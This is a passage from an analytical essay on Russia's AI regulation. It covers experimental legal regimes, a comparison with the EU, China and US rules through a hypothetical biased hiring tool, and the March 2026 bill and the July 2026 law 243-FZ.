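Participants in a regime can process depersonalised data without the consent of the people concerned, but such data are not always anonymous. A hospital record without a name may still contain a birth date, a district and a rare diagnosis, and someone with another database could work out whose it is. The general law forbids participants to pass the data on and requires them to destroy the data when they leave the regime. Somebody needs to check that they comply, since the patient is unlikely to know that a company has the record.

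Belikova, in *Experimental Legal Framework of Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, accepts that the Moscow rules have shortcomings but attributes the changes to personal data law to the move to a data economy. She thinks citizens' concerns and prejudices cancel out much of the benefit of AI and may need separate attention. But a data economy does not determine how much consent the law should require, and worrying about your medical records is not obviously a prejudice. Even the national AI portal, which reports that 32% of Russians distrust AI, calls their fears "not unfounded".

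Solomatin makes a better case for the regimes. He argues that companies will develop new technology anyway, and that a limited, supervised test can expose threats to people's rights before a product reaches everyone. The law partly supports him, since it bans restrictions on constitutional rights and sets rules on information and compensation. A driverless car with an inspector, an insurer and a remote operator is probably safer than one a company has quietly put on the road.

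Karliuk doesn't think the law is enough, however. He calls the guarantees against high-risk tests partly nominal and wants regulators and experts to follow each project throughout. He also finds the requirements for applicants somewhat formal, and would prefer wide discussion of each proposal and decisions that consider expert opinion. But he also criticises the approval process as so centralised that its costs may deter innovators. Efremov (2024) adds in *Prospects for the Development of Experimental Legal Regulation* that the rules on legal experiments are becoming more fragmented.

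Solomatin's two complaints are hard to resolve together, since closer supervision usually costs more. Officials could try to address both by spending less effort on admitting companies and more on monitoring them afterwards, because they can learn only so much from a draft programme about a car that will keep learning in traffic.

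## How does Russia's approach compare with those of the EU, China and the United States?

By late 2026, all four had some binding rules on AI. The EU has one general law, China has separate rules for particular kinds of AI services, and the United States has state and city laws but no general federal one. Russia's law of July 2026 covers only very large models, and its main safety duties apply to developers who seek a special status that brings state support. Anyone harmed by a smaller system in Russia still has to rely on older law.

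| | Russia | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding or voluntary | Binding law on large models, voluntary ethics code | Binding AI Act, some voluntary codes | Binding rules | Voluntary federal review, binding state and city laws |
| Scope | Models with at least 1 billion parameters, plus rules for fields such as medicine | General, with duties that rise with the risk of the use | Recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, public generative AI | Varies by place and use |
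| Duties before release | Checks for models seeking special status | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Security assessment and filing for services that could sway public opinion | No general federal duty, some local audits |
| Enforcement | No specific penalties yet | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Warnings, fines, suspension of services | State and city agencies, courts |
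| Remedies for people harmed | Civil, labour and data law | Complaints and explanations under the AI Act, compensation under other laws | Mainly data and civil law | Mainly lawsuits under general law |

The EU's AI Act (2024) bases its duties on a system's purpose. It bans a few uses, such as reading employees' emotions, and sets strict duties for high-risk ones, such as hiring and credit scoring. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The EU postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the high-risk duties apply, the EU and Russia differ less in practice than their legal texts suggest.

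China has regulated one kind of service at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms date from 2022, those on synthetic media and public generative AI from 2023, and compulsory labels for AI-generated content from September 2025. A company that offers the public a service that could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Generative services must also uphold "core socialist values".

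In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for the government to review advanced models before release, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026). Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and in August Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) was still following bills on consumer protection and developers' duties. Some states have their own rules. California, for example, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

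### One hiring tool in four places

Suppose a retail chain buys a program that ranks applicants for managers' jobs. The program learned from the chain's past hires, most of them men, and it gives a well-qualified woman a low score. The recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, so nobody looks at hers.

The EU classes this as a high-risk system. From December 2027, the software company will have to check its training data for bias, document the program and complete a conformity assessment, which it can usually carry out itself for a hiring tool. The chain will have to put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it uses the program. The woman will be able to ask what part the program played in the decision and complain to a national authority. Breaches of these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, but none of that money goes to her.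 She would need to seek compensation under equal-treatment or data protection law, both of which already apply.

In China the rules on generative AI would not cover the program, because the chain doesn't offer it to the public. The Personal Information Protection Law is more useful to her. It requires the chain to assess the risks before automating such decisions. She can demand an explanation of a decision that seriously affects her, and reject one the program made alone. If she claims damages for misuse of her data, the chain has to prove it was not at fault.

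In the United States, the rules protecting a woman whose job application is screened by AI depend on where the job is. New York City requires an independent bias audit no more than a year before the software is used, a public summary of the results and ten business days' notice to candidates. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. Where no such law exists, federal civil rights law still lets her challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes women, unless the employer can justify it. She might also sue the software company. In 2024, a federal court in California let a rejected applicant pursue claims against Workday, which sells hiring software, as an agent of the employers that used it.

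Russia's new AI law probably wouldn't apply. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the law doesn't cover specialised tools or traditional machine learning. If the software company had built its program on a large model such as Sberbank's GigaChat, the safety duties would fall on the model's developer, but only if the model had the special status.

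The Labour Code would help her more. It prohibits employers from refusing someone a job because of her sex, gives her a right to written reasons within seven working days, and lets her claim compensation in court. But the employer could write only that other candidates were stronger, and she would learn nothing about the program. She could also invoke the Personal Data Law's limits on purely automated decisions, though the chain could avoid these limits by having a recruiter approve the rankings. European and Chinese data law have a similar weakness.

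In all four places, the job applicant would seek compensation mainly under laws with few or no provisions on AI. The places differ more in who has to look for the bias. New York already requires the employer to check for it before anyone complains, and the EU will require the software company to do so from 2027. In Russia, the applicant has to suspect the bias and then find evidence of it.

### The UNESCO standard and Karliuk's comparison

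UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Neznamov and colleagues describe it as the first global ethical standard for AI and as non-binding soft law. Under the Recommendation, people should know when an AI system has informed a decision about them and be able to ask for an explanation. The rejected applicant could cite this to the chain but, because the Recommendation isn't binding, could not sue over it.

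Russia, China and the EU's member states all adopted the text, then regulated AI quite differently. The United States, which was not a member at the time, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. A standard compatible with so many systems puts little pressure on any of them to change, though it gives governments a common vocabulary.

Karliuk had left open whether an AI system should itself be legally responsible for harm. But UNESCO's Recommendation advises states not to give AI systems legal personality, and to keep responsibility with people and organisations.

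Karliuk has not compared these four systems. The most developed design his 2018 article discusses is the European Parliament's, which backs liability with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

Neither the EU nor Russia has adopted that design in full. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. A new directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require proof of fault. It would help a pedestrian hit by a defective self-driving car, but it doesn't cover the loss of a job. Russia requires participants in experimental legal regimes to have AI insurance, and its first general AI bill took a different approach to liability.

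### What the March 2026 bill would have done

Russian officials published that bill on 18 March 2026. It would have covered most civilian AI from 1 September 2027, regardless of model size. According to *The AI Law in Russia*, by the law firm BGP Litigation (2026), the bill divided duties according to each party's influence over the result.

Developers would have had to remove features that could lead to discrimination, document how a model worked and assess its likely risks. Operators, who run AI systems, would have had to test them for unlawful uses, keep a record of incidents, name the people responsible for safety and suspend a system that threatened life, health, property or state security. The owner of an AI service would have had to tell users they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious.

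The bill also created a register of "trusted" models. Government information systems, and important infrastructure belonging to state bodies and state corporations, could have used only models on this register. To get on it, a model had to meet security requirements from the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), process data only in Russia, and meet quality standards for its sector. BGP Litigation could not tell how a model used in several sectors would prove its quality. Diplo's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* interpreted the checks as a move towards tighter, more centralised state control.

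AI-generated audio and video would have needed labels that both people and machines could recognise. Social networks with 100,000 daily users would have had to look for unlabelled material and either delete it or warn people about it. The parties to a contract could still have agreed to leave the label off.

mv.legal's *Russia Unveils New AI Bill* describes the general liability rule as responsibility in proportion to fault. Developers, operators and service owners would have been liable for harm they knew about or should have foreseen, unless they could prove they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it. That is easier for a victim than having to prove carelessness. But BGP Litigation notes that operators would not have been liable for hidden defects in the AI.

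This exception matters most when a system learns to do something nobody predicted, the kind of case that worried Karliuk. If a self-driving car swerved on to a pavement because of such a defect, the operator could point to the exception and the developer could argue that no reasonable check would have found it. An injured pedestrian might then get nothing under the bill, although the Civil Code's rule on sources of increased danger requires no proof of fault. A court would have had to decide which rule prevailed. Both of Karliuk's texts predate the bill, so this argument is not his.

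The rejected applicant would have gained more from the bill, because she could have asked for an explanation of an autonomous decision and for a human to review it. BGP Litigation criticised the bill for setting no standard for the explanation and for offering weaker protection against automated decisions than the Personal Data Law already did.

### What parliament passed instead

The public consultation closed on 15 April. In May the government conceded one point to business by letting developers train models on any available data, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Denuo reports that experts from the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which advises on private law, thought parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright.

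The version that the government sent to the State Duma in June had a new title that referred to supporting AI development instead of regulating it. Deputies passed it in first reading on 7 July and in third reading the next day. The president signed it on 26 July as Law 243-FZ, and its general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, a year earlier than planned in the March bill.

The new law has just 13 articles. It leaves out detailed rules on liability. It also leaves out the trusted models, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), and the March version's ban on cross-border AI, according to Denuo. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the government's newspaper, reported that officials would decide later who should be responsible for harm and which systems to ban.

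What remains mostly promotes Russian models, in two categories. A Russian developer must carry out every stage of a *sovereign* model's development and be able to reproduce the whole process. A *national* model may include foreign components under an open-source licence, so a company could build one on a Chinese model such as DeepSeek. In both cases, a Russian state body or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must control the developer, and the model must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The model must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

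Developers of these models must keep them secure, set rules for their operation and maintain technical documentation. In return, they can receive state support and can train on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely accessible. These rules take effect on 1 March 2027.

Other companies have fewer obligations. Anyone who offers a large model must tell users who owns the results. Large platforms must let users label AI-generated content, but users don't have to label it. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the law makes violators liable in principle, but the authorities have not yet set any penalties.

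The law could become much stricter without another vote in parliament. From March 2027 the government can require organisations to use only sovereign or national models in areas it chooses. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, expect the government to start with state information systems but warn that it could extend the requirement to others. The law does not ban foreign models in general, and organisations have until September 2032 to switch systems already in use by March 2027 if those systems keep their data in Russia.

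Compulsory labels may also return. In August 2026 CNews reported on draft amendments to the AI law and the Civil Code that would make users label images, audio and video created with AI. But on 24 September Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told the broadcaster Vesti that the government was not planning a second package of measures. He said it was writing the detailed rules under the existing law, and he expected that putting the law into practice would take several years.

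Russia has therefore formally moved to binding law, but has imposed few new duties so far. A developer who does not want the special status can ignore most of the law, and the applicant's position has not changed.

### Three descriptions of the Russian model

Neznamov and colleagues, who work at Sberbank, call the Russian model a hybrid of law, ethics and technical standards. This description fits medicine well, since AI software that counts as a medical device needs state registration and there are 12 national standards for AI in clinical medicine. A 2023 law also requires websites to disclose their use of recommendation algorithms. Outside medicine, technical standards are often optional. Officials planned 131 AI standards for 2021–2024, but certification is voluntary, so the maker of the hiring program could sell it without certification.

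The label accurately describes the kinds of instruments Russia combines, but gives little indication of how strict the combination is. The EU also combines legislation with technical standards and voluntary codes. Neznamov and colleagues contrast Russia's "horizontal" model with the EU's universal Act, though lawyers usually use "horizontal" for laws like the Act, which cut across sectors. The July law has not brought Russia much closer to a cross-sector law, because it regulates one class of model and does not cover most uses.

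Maslova, Samoylovaskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, find that Russia prefers soft law and self-regulation to prohibitions, and they welcome this as a way to avoid premature bureaucracy. They also see similarities with Europe in the priority given to human security, data protection and the level of risk. The March bill is evidence for the similarity on risk, since its requirements would have depended on the likelihood and scale of harm.

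The July law makes Russia's approach less similar to the EU's. The EU imposes strict duties on the hiring program because of how it can affect applicants. The Russian law applies mainly on the basis of a model's size and who controls its developer, so it doesn't cover a small program that rejects thousands of people but may cover a large one used to write birthday greetings. Russia and the EU are now most clearly alike in data protection, where both restrict purely automated decisions.

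Ignatov and Kerimi (2025), in *Russia’s securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, use securitisation theory, which describes how governments present an issue as a security threat to justify exceptional measures. They examined eight conditions for control over AI, including data, computing power, electricity and regulation. In early 2025 they found that security thinking already dominated most of these, with the FSB and the communications regulator Roskomnadzor especially influential. Regulation was one of two exceptions, but they expected security to prevail over market interests there too.

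The March bill seemed to confirm the prediction, since it gave the FSB a role in approving models. The July law partly contradicts the prediction, because it omits the register of trusted models and includes several concessions to business. It is also hard to call an ordinary statute an exceptional measure, even one that went from first to third reading in a day.

But Ignatov and Kerimi were right about the direction in other respects. Grigorenko told *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* in June that the bill was directly connected to technological sovereignty and the security of key information systems. The government has yet to decide how to check models, so the security agencies could regain a role through the detailed rules. According to the Moskva news agency, the bill also allowed the president to issue special rules, without a new statute, for using large models in defence, policing and public administration.

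The test of moral values brings Russia closer to China, but China applies its content rules to services offered to the public generally, while Russia tests only models that seek the special status. That difference will shrink if the Russian government makes such models compulsory in many sectors.

Security and market interests may coincide for the largest Russian developers, although Ignatov and Kerimi treat them as competing. State-controlled Sberbank could receive public support for GigaChat, free use of copyrighted material and customers who are not allowed to choose a foreign competitor. Smaller companies that build their products on foreign models would bear much of the burden.
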